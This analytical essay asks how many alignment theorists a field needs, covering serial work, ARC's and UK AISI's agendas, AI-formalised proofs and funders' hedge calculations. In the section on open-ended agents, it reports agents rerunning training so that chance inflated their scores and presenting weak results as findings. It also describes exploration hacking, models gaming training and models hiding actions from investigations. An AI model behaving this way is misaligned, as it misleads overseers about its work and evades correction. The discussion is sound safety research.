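None of these versions implies a minimum scale. If adding researchers doesn't speed up work on a single path, a theorist working alone gets as far along it as one in a large organisation, and a larger field helps by covering more paths. Soares's argument is discouraging for a funder who wants to pay for faster progress, but much less so for one who can only afford a few people.

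In Kenna and Berche's model, b is the contribution from each pair of colleagues. Soares is in effect claiming that b is close to zero between leading alignment theorists, while Resolution is betting that it is large. His evidence is personal experience with a handful of people, and his conclusion follows partly from whom he counts. He sets aside incremental work and considers only people who can open up a promising direction of their own, so you would expect their directions to differ. Researchers who join an existing programme can certainly contribute to it. For example, five people wrote the logical induction paper, and six developed ARC's estimator for random networks. But Soares could accept both examples, because he allows that a leader can work faster with help.

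### Work that has to happen in order

In an earlier post, *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares explains why he thinks time is scarcer than people. He distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, in which each step must wait for the one before. In the toy model that readers of the post discuss, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year projects, and the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

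In the model, serial work sets a maximum useful group size of 40 people but no minimum. The whole job takes 250 years with 4 people, 50 years with 20, and 25 years with 40, so speed increases in proportion to group size up to that point. Adding more people doesn't help, and a group of 400 still takes 25 years.

Soares thinks many researchers could share the work of observing how an AI system behaves and thinks, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is serial work, in which each step depends on the last. He compares it to general relativity and to Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to retreat for several years and rework the ideas. In the worst case, he says, a new generation has to grow up with the half-finished concepts before anyone can replace them. If that has to happen three times, he thinks a field with five years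 left will probably fail, whatever its size.

History partly supports the argument that conceptual work is serial and done in isolation. The stages of general relativity had to come in order, but Einstein had Grossmann's help and Grothendieck had his seminar, so neither worked entirely alone. The development of quantum mechanics shows that conceptual work is not always serial.

If the work is mostly serial, starting early matters more than hiring many people. In Soares's model, four people who start ten years early complete ten years of each serial project, and later hiring cannot make up for that time. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Returning to ARC*, where he wants theorists to do much of the thinking in advance. If existing methods break down, he expects people to gain months or years, not decades, to find another approach, and to spend much of that time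 dealing with emergencies.

### Whether stacking begins with well-defined problems

Mike Winer's view that ARC's estimator problems are highly parallelizable does not necessarily conflict with Soares's, because Winer was describing people who had accepted the same problem, while Soares was describing leaders who had not agreed on one. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post connected the two situations, arguing that once someone has invented a framework, a great many people can work in parallel on implementing it, extending it and improving it against established measures.

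ARC's estimators fit this description well, because every project is tested against sampling in the same way. Academics can work on the type of computation they already understand without adopting ARC's whole view of alignment. ARC still learns important lessons from each new type of network it handles, so the projects can help one another as well as divide up the work.

ARC's public contest is a practical trial of this approach. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the total prize money at more than $150,000. The phase that opened on 18 June 2026 deepened the target network from 8 layers to 32 and quadrupled the computation allowed. Strangers can take part because the contest has an agreed way to score entries. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, later rounds will also include a prize for the best algorithmic idea explained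 in a technical report. That prize matters more for stacking, because other researchers can build on an entry only if they know how it works.

However, Winer's claim covers only one part of ARC's agenda. ARC cannot hand its questions about real data to outsiders until someone separates out self-contained pieces, and mechanistic anomaly detection is not yet defined well enough to hand to anyone. ARC lists only five full-time researchers, so few people are available to turn these vague problems into ones outsiders can work on.

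UK AISI's alignment team set out to create shareable problems before several of its members helped to found Resolution. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the method. The team sketches a safety case, an argument that an AI system is safe to use for some purpose, and splits the main claim into smaller ones until each becomes a precise theoretical statement or a clean experiment that many people can attempt.

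The team's safety case for debate rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the AI systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if they play it well.
- The systems behave similarly after training.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying out behaviour that training would reinforce. The second could fail because a dishonest debater can sometimes quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. A learning theorist can work on exploration hacking while a complexity theorist works on the misleading arguments, and each can assume the other will succeed.

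In May 2025 UK AISI estimated that there were already enough problems for the number of alignment theorists to grow tenfold. It called most of these problems "parallelizable and modular", since people can understand them separately and solve them in any order. If this is right, the field could grow much larger before newcomers had nothing useful to do. One reader did not expect debate to work but still thought the smaller problems would be broadly useful.

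But many of the open problems in the same agenda are, by its own account, not yet concrete enough to work on. Three of its seven theoretical topics require researchers to formalise an idea, such as what it means for an AI to be honest. This is the kind of work Soares expects to be serial. The tenfold estimate is therefore partly a forecast that someone will find the missing definitions.

The search for definitions may also overlap with the work that uses them. RESI, another new nonprofit for safety theory, brings together researchers from cryptography and other fields with experience making vague concepts precise. They expect definitions and mechanisms to develop together, because a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility proof may show that a problem needs restating. Physicists likewise improved the concepts of quantum mechanics by applying an incomplete theory. If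 alignment theory develops this way, extra people could be useful before the definitions are settled.

Stacking probably does begin when a programme has problems with a clear test, as it did in the first Polymath project. ARC's experience is good evidence that people can share such problems, but it is not yet good evidence that sharing them will complete the programme sooner. In Soares's model, a large group finishes the 900 person-years of parallel work early but still has to wait for the 25-year projects to finish.

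### Size and method

A larger group helps only if it uses a method that can work. In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for a much larger alignment effort but doubted that theory should be a big part of it. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members. He called for top machine learning researchers to join the field and for billion-dollar projects comparable to the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

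These figures are now out of date, and McAleese's 2025 estimate of about 600 technical researchers is twice as high. Aschenbrenner's doubts about theory don't depend on the size of the field. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by rough intuition, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He was therefore sceptical of both ARC's mathematics and MIRI's more abstract work. Hiring more theorists would not answer this objection, because if no efficient method can explain a trained network, 40 people will fail to find one just as 5 would.

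This view has gained some support since 2023, because theory groups had still not changed how companies build frontier models by mid-2026. But Aschenbrenner's evidence comes mainly from work on making AI more capable, where developers can usually test a change and try again if it fails. It is less relevant to aligning systems that people cannot reliably supervise, which he considered the core of the problem. He also praised research that uses conceptual arguments to find methods that might work on superhuman systems, then tests those methods on current ones. Resolution's plan to combine theory with experiments is closer to this than to the abstract work he criticised.

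Aschenbrenner also argued that the failure to solve alignment by 2023 was almost no evidence that it was unsolvable, because an effort of the same size and quality could not have built GPT-4 either. The inference is sound if small efforts rarely succeed even on solvable problems. For example, if the existing effort had a 2% chance of solving alignment by then, assuming it is solvable, its failure would lower the odds that alignment is solvable by only 2%.

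However, he assumed that the effort was too small to succeed, and his comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence of this for theory. Building a large language model takes enormous computing power and a lot of engineering, whereas Turing needed neither to define computation. The same assumption would also count against a small hedge, because a funder who thinks a few hundred people failed because they were too few should not expect a dozen to succeed, unless theory depends less on the number of researchers than the rest of alignment research does.

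Resolution may eventually provide better evidence about group size. If Soares's claim is right, its research directors will pursue largely separate programmes, each at about the speed it would have had elsewhere. The founders' argument implies that Resolution will produce results that combine two areas and that neither group could have reached alone. A few such results would be evidence that leading alignment theorists can speed one another up, but they wouldn't establish that 40 people are necessary, because two small groups in regular contact might have produced the same results.

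## Whether AI assistance changes the minimum

Most arguments about how many theorists a field needs assume that people do all the proving and checking. In 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) took over much of this work in parts of mathematics. They could reduce the number of people alignment theory needs, but they could also increase the money it needs if using them well requires engineers, security and a lot of computation.

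### What people contributed to AI proofs

In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic used dozens of agents running its Claude models to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Wiles's proof leaves out steps that specialists find obvious and relies on centuries of earlier results, few of which were available in Lean. Mathematicians expected translating the proof to take years. Anthropic reported that September that the agents had finished in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

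People supplied very little of the mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the run, occasionally told the agents which part to work on next. The agents wrote the intermediate statements. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

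However, the run depended on more human work than one researcher's instructions. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which, so an agent can always find one that is ready to prove. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, names four people who built the platform. The agents also followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

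Newer models need less of this support. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents produced the proof in 28.7 hours, using an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me and with no researcher directing them. But the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas from the first run, so they already had much of the plan. The team also had to give each agent its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents.

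Both runs translated a proof that mathematicians already had, whereas OpenAI's results of October 2026 were new. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and that OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

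Some of this mathematics is close to alignment theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, includes results in circuit complexity and lattice cryptography. ARC's research on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory, and Resolution thinks people or methods from other parts of complexity theory may be able to settle them. A small group that can state such a conjecture precisely may no longer need to employ a complexity theorist to prove it.

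AI may also reduce the need for referees, who would be hard to find in a field as small as alignment theory. If agents can translate a long proof into Lean, a group of four can be confident that the proof is valid without finding outside specialists to check it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Anthropic that people currently do most of the checking of AI-generated mathematics, typically at extremely high cost, and that this kind of automatic translation will make rigorous checks possible.

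### Agents on open-ended questions

Agents have done much worse when nobody gives them a precise statement to prove. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a method that achieved 35% of the human-designed method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much the agent's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

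Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Researchers had to check everything by hand, which used up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the original authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

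More money would probably not have saved these projects, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

A human theorist could make better use of the same criticism. An AI reviewer that notices real flaws could do some of the work of the close collaborators theorists seem to depend on. This would help isolated theorists most.

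Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and the authors who graded the papers knew that AI had written them. The models have also improved since. But in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. None of these tests involved alignment theory, where a proof can sometimes expose an error that an experiment would miss.

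### How far the headcount could fall

No published study seems to measure how much AI speeds up work inside an alignment theory group. The nearest evidence is a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) estimates that people using Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people using an older Claude model achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compares two models, it doesn't show the speed-up over working without AI. The task also has a clear measure of success, which much theoretical work lacks.

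The effect on headcount depends mostly on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose AI makes a fraction p of a theorist's work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The time needed falls to

1 − p + p/s

of what it was. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. A theory that requires 100 person-years within five years would need 20 people without AI. The table shows how many it would need if AI made its share of the work 100 times faster.

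| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 1.2 |

If AI helps with only half the work, the minimum would still be 10 people even if the agents were infinitely fast. Likewise, a serial project in Soares's model that takes 25 years would still take at least 12.5 if half of that time is human thought that AI cannot speed up. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking what the agents produce.

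ARC's search for better estimators may be near the bottom of the table, because an agent can write an algorithm, compare it with sampling and try again without asking anyone. Agent foundations is probably nearer the top, because its researchers spend much of their time deciding what to prove, whereas OpenAI's model started from problems that mathematicians had already stated.

If the minimum is a number of working hours, AI agents can supply many of them, so fewer people are needed. Agents help less if theorists need several people with different ideas about what the problem is. A thousand copies of one model may share blind spots, so they don't necessarily replace a thousand independent researchers.

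### Whether the budget has to rise

Resolution argues that serious automation requires more engineering than small nonprofits can easily manage, and that security adds to the cost. It expects most of its impact to come from highly successful automation, which would use a great many tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. If it can show that agents can usefully pursue many investigations in parallel, it is prepared to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million. The money would pay for running models and for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution rules out large training runs of its own.

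The results in mathematics were much cheaper than this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. The first Fermat run used about 6 billion output tokens, and the second used about 2 billion. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results cost $100–1,000 each, based on the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation reported in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

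| Work | Approximate cost of running the model |
|---|---|
| First Fermat run | $240,000 |
| Second Fermat run | $80,000 |
| One of OpenAI's October results | $100–1,000 |
| One of those results, with a share of the failures | $1,100–11,000 |

The Fermat figures leave out staff, computers and the text the agents read, but the first Fermat run would have cost only about a quarter of what MIRI paid in salaries in 2016. Anthropic's researchers also needed just three personal subscriptions and three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The last row assumes that a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one. This matters because the model made almost 11 attempts for every problem on which it had something to publish.

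These costs are low partly because the goals were fixed in advance. Someone exploring a vague question may run hundreds of investigations before one produces a useful result. Difficult results can also cost far more than the average. OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never ruled them out, and Leech and colleagues infer that this took much more than three hours of computation.

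Access may be a bigger obstacle than price. OpenAI's October results and the first Fermat run both came from unreleased models. But by November, three months after that first run, anyone could buy Fable 5.2, an early version of which had reproduced the proof. If companies keep releasing models this quickly, a group without special security would work a few months behind the frontier, a disadvantage that should not stop it from producing results. Resolution expects companies to withhold some models for longer, which would make its investment in security worth more.

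ARC already used AI extensively when it advertised in 2026 for an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools, organise how the group uses AI, and secure access to models and computing power. In ARC's judgement, then, a small theory group needs at least one such specialist. Hiring one adds a salary and a bill for tokens to the minimum budget, rather than tens of millions of dollars.

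Resolution's plan is more ambitious than ARC's because Resolution wants to automate work across several research areas and combine the results. It expects the early stages to resemble programming with AI, in which people and models take turns and gradually build something large, rather than giving agents a prompt and leaving them alone. Much of the work would be mundane, such as writing tests or having a model from one company check the output of another's. This may well need dozens of engineers and theorists, but that would be a minimum for Resolution's version of automation. A group working on one well-defined problem could manage with far fewer.

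### Definitions and judgement

In the first Fermat run, people wrote one line of Lean and agents wrote about 13 million. Nobody can yet write the equivalent line for alignment, because it would have to define what it means for an AI to do what people intend.

Suppose a theorist asks agents to prove that a training procedure produces honest models, and defines an honest answer as one that careful human raters would approve. The agents might produce a proof that Lean accepts. But a model that fools every rater also meets this definition, as in Christiano's story about the tampered cameras, so the model could be dishonest even though the theorem is true. Lean can't detect this mistake because it checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether the statement captures what the theorist meant.

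Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. When it launched in June 2026, it thought models were clearly worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It also warned that mistakes in work that relies on such judgement are sometimes very hard to catch, citing *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion. A poor definition can be harder to catch than a false theorem because there may be no faulty step to find, and researchers can build years of valid proofs on it before anyone notices that they are about the wrong thing.

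Resolution hopes to catch more of these mistakes by testing each idea with both theory and experiment. Suppose 5% of the ideas agents produce are real progress, and a test accepts 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 45 good ones and 95 bad ones pass, so only 32% of the accepted ideas are good. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 40 good ideas and 10 bad ones pass both, and the share of good ideas rises to 81%.

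This advantage of combining theory with experiment does not require a large organisation. But it depends on the two tests failing in different ways. If a theorist assumes that a superhuman model will behave like today's models, and then runs the experiments on today's models, the same bad idea will pass both tests.

Agents can also help people find bad definitions. Leech and colleagues report that 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. During the Fermat run, an agent claimed that a certain statement was false in general, and was about to soften that claim when it found a counterexample that proved it right. An alignment theorist could likewise propose a definition and ask agents to construct an unsafe system that satisfies it. That would automate part of Christiano's method of looking for failure stories, at least for ideas precise enough to state formally. The theorist could then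 reject in an afternoon a proposal that might otherwise have taken weeks to rule out.

Someone would still have to decide whether the counterexample matters and what to try next. AI therefore seems likely to reduce the number of people needed to develop a definition much more than the number needed to find one. Finding one may already take only a few people, since Turing found his alone, but they have to be unusually good at it.

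Automation could make such people harder to train. Resolution notes that researchers currently develop this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. Doctoral students get much of that experience by proving modest theorems under a supervisor, which is the work agents now do best. A field that used agents instead of students could get by with very few theorists for several years and then have nobody to replace them.

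## What the answer implies for a hedge of a few million dollars a year

A few million dollars a year would pay for roughly 5 to 15 alignment theorists. If funders knew that the minimum was 20, a group this small would look like a waste of money. If there is no minimum, or nobody knows what it is, the group may be worth funding even though it will probably fail.

### What makes spending a hedge

A hedge is a modest investment meant to pay off mainly if the favoured approach fails. Its value is roughly

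V = P(F) × P(S|F) × r,

where P(F) is the chance that the favoured approach fails, P(S|F) is the chance that the hedge succeeds in that case, and r is the share of the resulting harm that success would prevent. If any of these is close to zero, the hedge is worth very little.

A project's overall chance of success can therefore be misleading. Suppose mainstream methods have a 25% chance of failing, and two theory projects each have a 10% chance of success overall. One is independent of mainstream methods, so its chance is 10% whether they work or not. The other relies on them and has a 13% chance if they work but only 1% if they fail. As a hedge, the independent project is ten times as valuable as the other.

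A small team that plans to make up for its size with AI agents may still depend on mainstream alignment methods. If those methods fail because models learn to produce work that merely looks good, the agents' ideas about what to prove become unreliable just when the team needs them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may still be "slop" in that situation. Proofs that Lean can check would be more reliable.

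Christiano argues that ARC's approach is independent in the necessary way. ARC wants to estimate how a model would behave in situations that developers can't create in the lab, then train the model directly on those estimates, rather than adjust training and hope that models don't learn to game it. In a comment on the post, Christiano says ARC's approach would probably work even if every competitive form of training produced models that game their training.

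Success also helps only if the theory arrives before an irreversible failure and leads to a method developers will use. They are unlikely to use one that costs far more than training the model did. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales less well than training.

### How an uncertain threshold becomes a smooth curve

Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one. If it were known to be 20 people, adding a 20th person would turn a group that produces little into one that is large enough. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 40 people. The chance that a group is large enough is then 25% with 5 people, 50% with 10, 75% with 20 and 100% with 40. With more possible thresholds, the steps get smaller and approach a smooth curve.

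Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what this curve looks like for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten. He assumes that a problem has some difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D resources and not at all before then. Someone very unsure about D might think it as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8, or between 100 and 200. In other words, they spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale. If x and y are the lowest and highest plausible values, the chance that z resources are enough is

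P(z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Every doubling of resources adds the same amount to this chance, so the returns are logarithmic.

The table applies the formula to the number of people in a theory group. It is only an illustration, and assumes the threshold is somewhere between 2 and 200 people. Each doubling of the group then adds about 0.15 to the chance that it is large enough, so a group of 8, two doublings above 2, has a 0.30 chance. The proportional column instead assumes that the chance rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at 200 people. The costs assume $300,000 a year per researcher, including overheads and AI use.

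| People | Cost per year | Threshold known to be 20 | Proportional returns | Threshold uncertain, 2–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.2 million | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 8 | $2.4 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 20 | $6 million | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 60 | $18 million | 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Someone can be certain that a minimum scale exists and still think a small group is worth funding. In the last column there is always a sharp threshold, but the funder doesn't know whether 8 people are enough to meet it. A group of 8 costs less than a seventh as much as a group of 60 and has about two fifths the chance of being large enough. Adding one person raises that chance by about 2.6 percentage points for a group of 8, but by only about 0.4 for a group of 60.

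The chance that a budget pays for enough people also depends on the cost per researcher. ARC spent about $175,000 per employee in 2022, while Resolution's base grant, divided among 60 people over three years, would come to $600,000 per person per year. At $300,000 per researcher, a budget of $3 million a year pays for 10 people, and the chance that 10 are enough is 0.35. At $600,000, it pays for 5, and the chance falls to 0.20.

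### How much depends on the assumptions

The range of 2 to 200 is narrower than Cotton-Barratt had in mind. His rough test for extreme uncertainty is that no tenfold range, such as 5 to 50, has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer, but in the example that range has a 50% chance. Raising the upper end to 20,000 lowers the chances to 0.15 for 8 people and 0.37 for 60. The small group still has two fifths of the large group's chance, so the upper end hardly affects the choice between them.

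The lower end matters much more. If the threshold can't be below 10, the group of 8 has no chance, while the group of 60 still has a 0.60 chance. In a similar example from Cotton-Barratt, a task of unknown difficulty comes with a predictable chore that requires 1,000 units, so investing less achieves nothing. Heavy security or engineering costs could have this effect on alignment theory. Without such costs, the case histories favour setting the lower end low, since Turing worked alone and Einstein mainly needed Grossmann's help.

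Some small groups have tried to develop a theory and not finished. Their failure doesn't rule out 8 people being enough, because a group that is large enough can still fail. Suppose that even if 12 people were enough, a group that size would have had only a 10% chance of finishing by now. Its failure then lowers the probability that 8 people are enough from 0.30 to 0.28.

Cotton-Barratt's formula uses total resources, not the number of people working at once. If the requirement is a total, a small group gets closer to it every year. With a requirement somewhere between 2 and 2,000 person-years, 8 people have a 0.20 chance of meeting it after one year and 0.53 after ten. If the requirement is instead a number of people working at once, working for longer doesn't raise the group's chance of meeting it.

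The hedge's value also depends on who else counts toward the threshold. If the threshold applies to the whole field and 60 people already work on suitable theory, adding 8 more raises the chance of reaching it by less than 3 percentage points, not 30. Resolution's growth could therefore make another funder's hedge less valuable. This effect would be smaller if the new group pursues a different idea and can't use Resolution's results.

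In a follow-up post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field can have logarithmic returns in practice, not just in expectation, because it contains many problems of very different difficulty. The post's evidence includes drug approvals and historical research progress. But the argument excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next, and it is less reliable near the beginning or end of a field. Alignment theory is near its beginning, and a funder who buys a hedge is hoping for one very valuable discovery, so the single-problem formula fits better.

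Under that formula, steady progress may also be less reassuring than it looks. Cotton-Barratt points out that one part of a problem can contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving the other parts barely helps. ARC's estimators for random networks could be an example, if the structure that training creates is the hard part.

### Christiano's estimates

*Returning to ARC* gives the most specific public estimates of what such a hedge is worth. It puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at roughly 10%. Counting some smaller benefits too, Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent" of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

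Christiano uses "break down" to mean that developers can't use existing methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. ARC's most ambitious goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that researchers can't answer by sampling. These goals depend on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds.

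The fall from 20% to 19.6% is much smaller than 10% might suggest. Christiano doesn't give the full calculation, but one set of assumptions that produces it is that success would halve the risk, and that 40% of ARC's chance of success depends on doing the work now. The reduction is then

20% × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 percentage points.

If ARC's ideas would be easy to recreate later, the reduction is smaller. The 10% is also an overall chance of success, which could differ from the chance of success if existing methods break down. For example, methods might break down mainly when AI progress is fast and ARC has less time.

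Christiano knows the research better than almost any outsider, but he is ARC's executive director and the post advertises jobs there, so he has incentives to be optimistic. A funder could allow for this by checking whether the hedge still makes sense at a tenth of the estimated benefit. Eight researchers at $300,000 a year for three years would cost $7.2 million. If they reduced the chance of an AI takeover by the full 0.4 percentage points, each point would cost $18 million, or $180 million at a tenth of the benefit. Even $180 million seems a low price for a one-point reduction, but ARC plans to grow, so its real costs will probably be higher.

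Christiano also presents the bet as one of many. If 50 projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, a 20% risk would fall to about 7%. Most would fail, as ARC probably will, and the benefit would come from the few that succeeded.

Some commenters on the post thought its estimates undervalued a hedge, and others thought they overvalued it. One doubted that any alignment technique now in use has a realistic chance of working on much more capable systems. If that is right, the chance of a breakdown is well above 30%, and a hedge is worth more. Another argued that alignment is a relation between a model, people's intentions and the circumstances, so even a complete explanation of a model's computation would not settle which behaviour is acceptable. ARC could then achieve its goals and, if this argument is right, prevent much less harm than Christiano expects. Christiano admits it is not obvious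 that ARC's methods would solve the core problem.

### Keeping people and ideas ready

A small group can also be valuable because it makes later expansion possible. Christiano wants theorists to do much of their thinking before existing methods break down, because any delay secured afterwards may be short. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

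Suppose a breakdown becomes clear two years before the deadline, and funders immediately offer to pay for 60 theorists. Without an existing group, recruiting people, agreeing on problems and training newcomers might take 18 months, which would leave 6 months for research, or 30 person-years. If an existing group of 8 experienced people could cut the preparation to 6 months, the 60 theorists would have 18 months for research, or 90 person-years. The extra 60 person-years are more than the 40 that the group of 8 would have worked in the previous five years.

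Even if the threshold were known to be 20 people, a smaller group could be worth funding as preparation. It would produce little by itself, but funders could expand it past the threshold quickly. Christiano notes that AI systems will also have trouble dividing up work over a very short period, so AI assistance doesn't remove the need to prepare.

But the ideas have to remain relevant. Christiano thinks his 2016 description of how people might build advanced AI fits the AI of 2026 well, and he expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. By contrast, much of MIRI's agent foundations research had little to do with the deep learning systems that developers went on to build. A group that keeps its ideas ready should therefore continue testing them on current models where it can.

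A funder can also stop early if a programme fails quickly, as Christiano thinks ARC's might. Suppose a five-year programme costs $3 million a year and has a 50% chance of clearly failing in its first year. If the funder stops when that happens, the expected cost is $9 million instead of $15 million. This only works for a programme with a clear test. The same rule might have ended useful work in early quantum computing, which grew slowly for two decades.

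### False reassurance and scarce researchers

A backup can make people less careful. A company might point to theoretical research to justify training a more dangerous model, or a government might postpone regulation because experts are working on a solution. Christiano estimates that ARC reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If ARC's existence led others to raise the risk by the same amount, the benefit would disappear. There is no good evidence on how likely this is, but a backup with a 10% chance of success is a poor reason to take extra risks.

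Partial success could mislead people in a more technical way. Christiano expects a working version of ARC's method to estimate the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. But if the model could hide its actions from any investigation, the estimate would stay low. Christiano thinks even this would be a huge advance, but calls it "far from bulletproof". A developer who treated a low estimate as proof of safety could be worse off than one with no estimate.

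Funders can reduce both dangers by saying in advance which results would justify relying on the work. An accurate estimator for trained networks would be a useful milestone for ARC, but it would not be enough to justify deploying a model that developers would otherwise consider unsafe.

A hedge also needs experienced people, who are harder to find than money. Christiano says one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods could work in 70–80% of cases, but developers may still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. Suppose the takeover risk is 20% and half of it comes from poor implementation. By Christiano's estimate, ARC removes 0.4 percentage points of the total risk. A similar team doing mainstream work could match this by removing 4% of the risk from poor implementation. If senior researchers would have removed more than that in mainstream work, moving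 them into theory would increase the total risk.

The hedge draws fewer people away from other alignment work if it employs people who would not otherwise be in the field, such as complexity theorists, or gives existing theorists more support. ARC is hiring a chief of staff to manage everything except research direction, which should leave Christiano more time for research. He still advises governments and developers, including one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and may do more of this later. Few people could do either job as well, so the time he spends on one is hard to replace in the other.

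### One larger group or several small ones

Suppose a funder can spend $7.2 million a year, enough for 24 theorists. If a group is known to need at least 20 theorists to produce much, one group of 24 is clearly better than three groups of 8.

If the threshold is uncertain, the small groups do better than one might expect. Suppose again that it lies between 2 and 200 and is the same for every group. The group of 24 has a 54% chance of being large enough, and the groups of 8 have a 30% chance. Suppose also that any group above the threshold has a 10% chance of success, and that the small groups try different ideas whose chances are independent. The large group then has a 5.4% chance of success, while the chance that at least one small group succeeds is

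0.30 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 8.1%.

To be the better choice, the large group would need about a 15% chance of success once above the threshold, instead of 10%. Its chance could be that high if its members sped one another up or combined their results, as Resolution's founders hope. This is less likely if leading theorists pursue separate directions, as Soares found.

The advantage of splitting disappears on a smaller budget. One group of 8 people has a 3.0% chance of success, and two groups of 4 have a combined chance of 2.9%. Four groups of 2 have no chance, because they are at the bottom of the range. A funder with about $2.4 million a year therefore has no strong reason to divide the money, unless it is adding to groups that already exist.

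Adding to an existing group makes more sense if the threshold is probably a little above its current size. For example, eight more people would take ARC, which has five full-time researchers, past a threshold of 12, but a new group of eight would fall short. If the threshold is uncertain between 2 and 200, expanding ARC to 13 raises its chance of being large enough by 21 percentage points, from 20% to 41%, while a new group of eight has a 30% chance. The new group can also try a different idea. It looks slightly better on these numbers, but only if it can find a leader as good as ARC's. ARC also has well-defined problems ready for newcomers.

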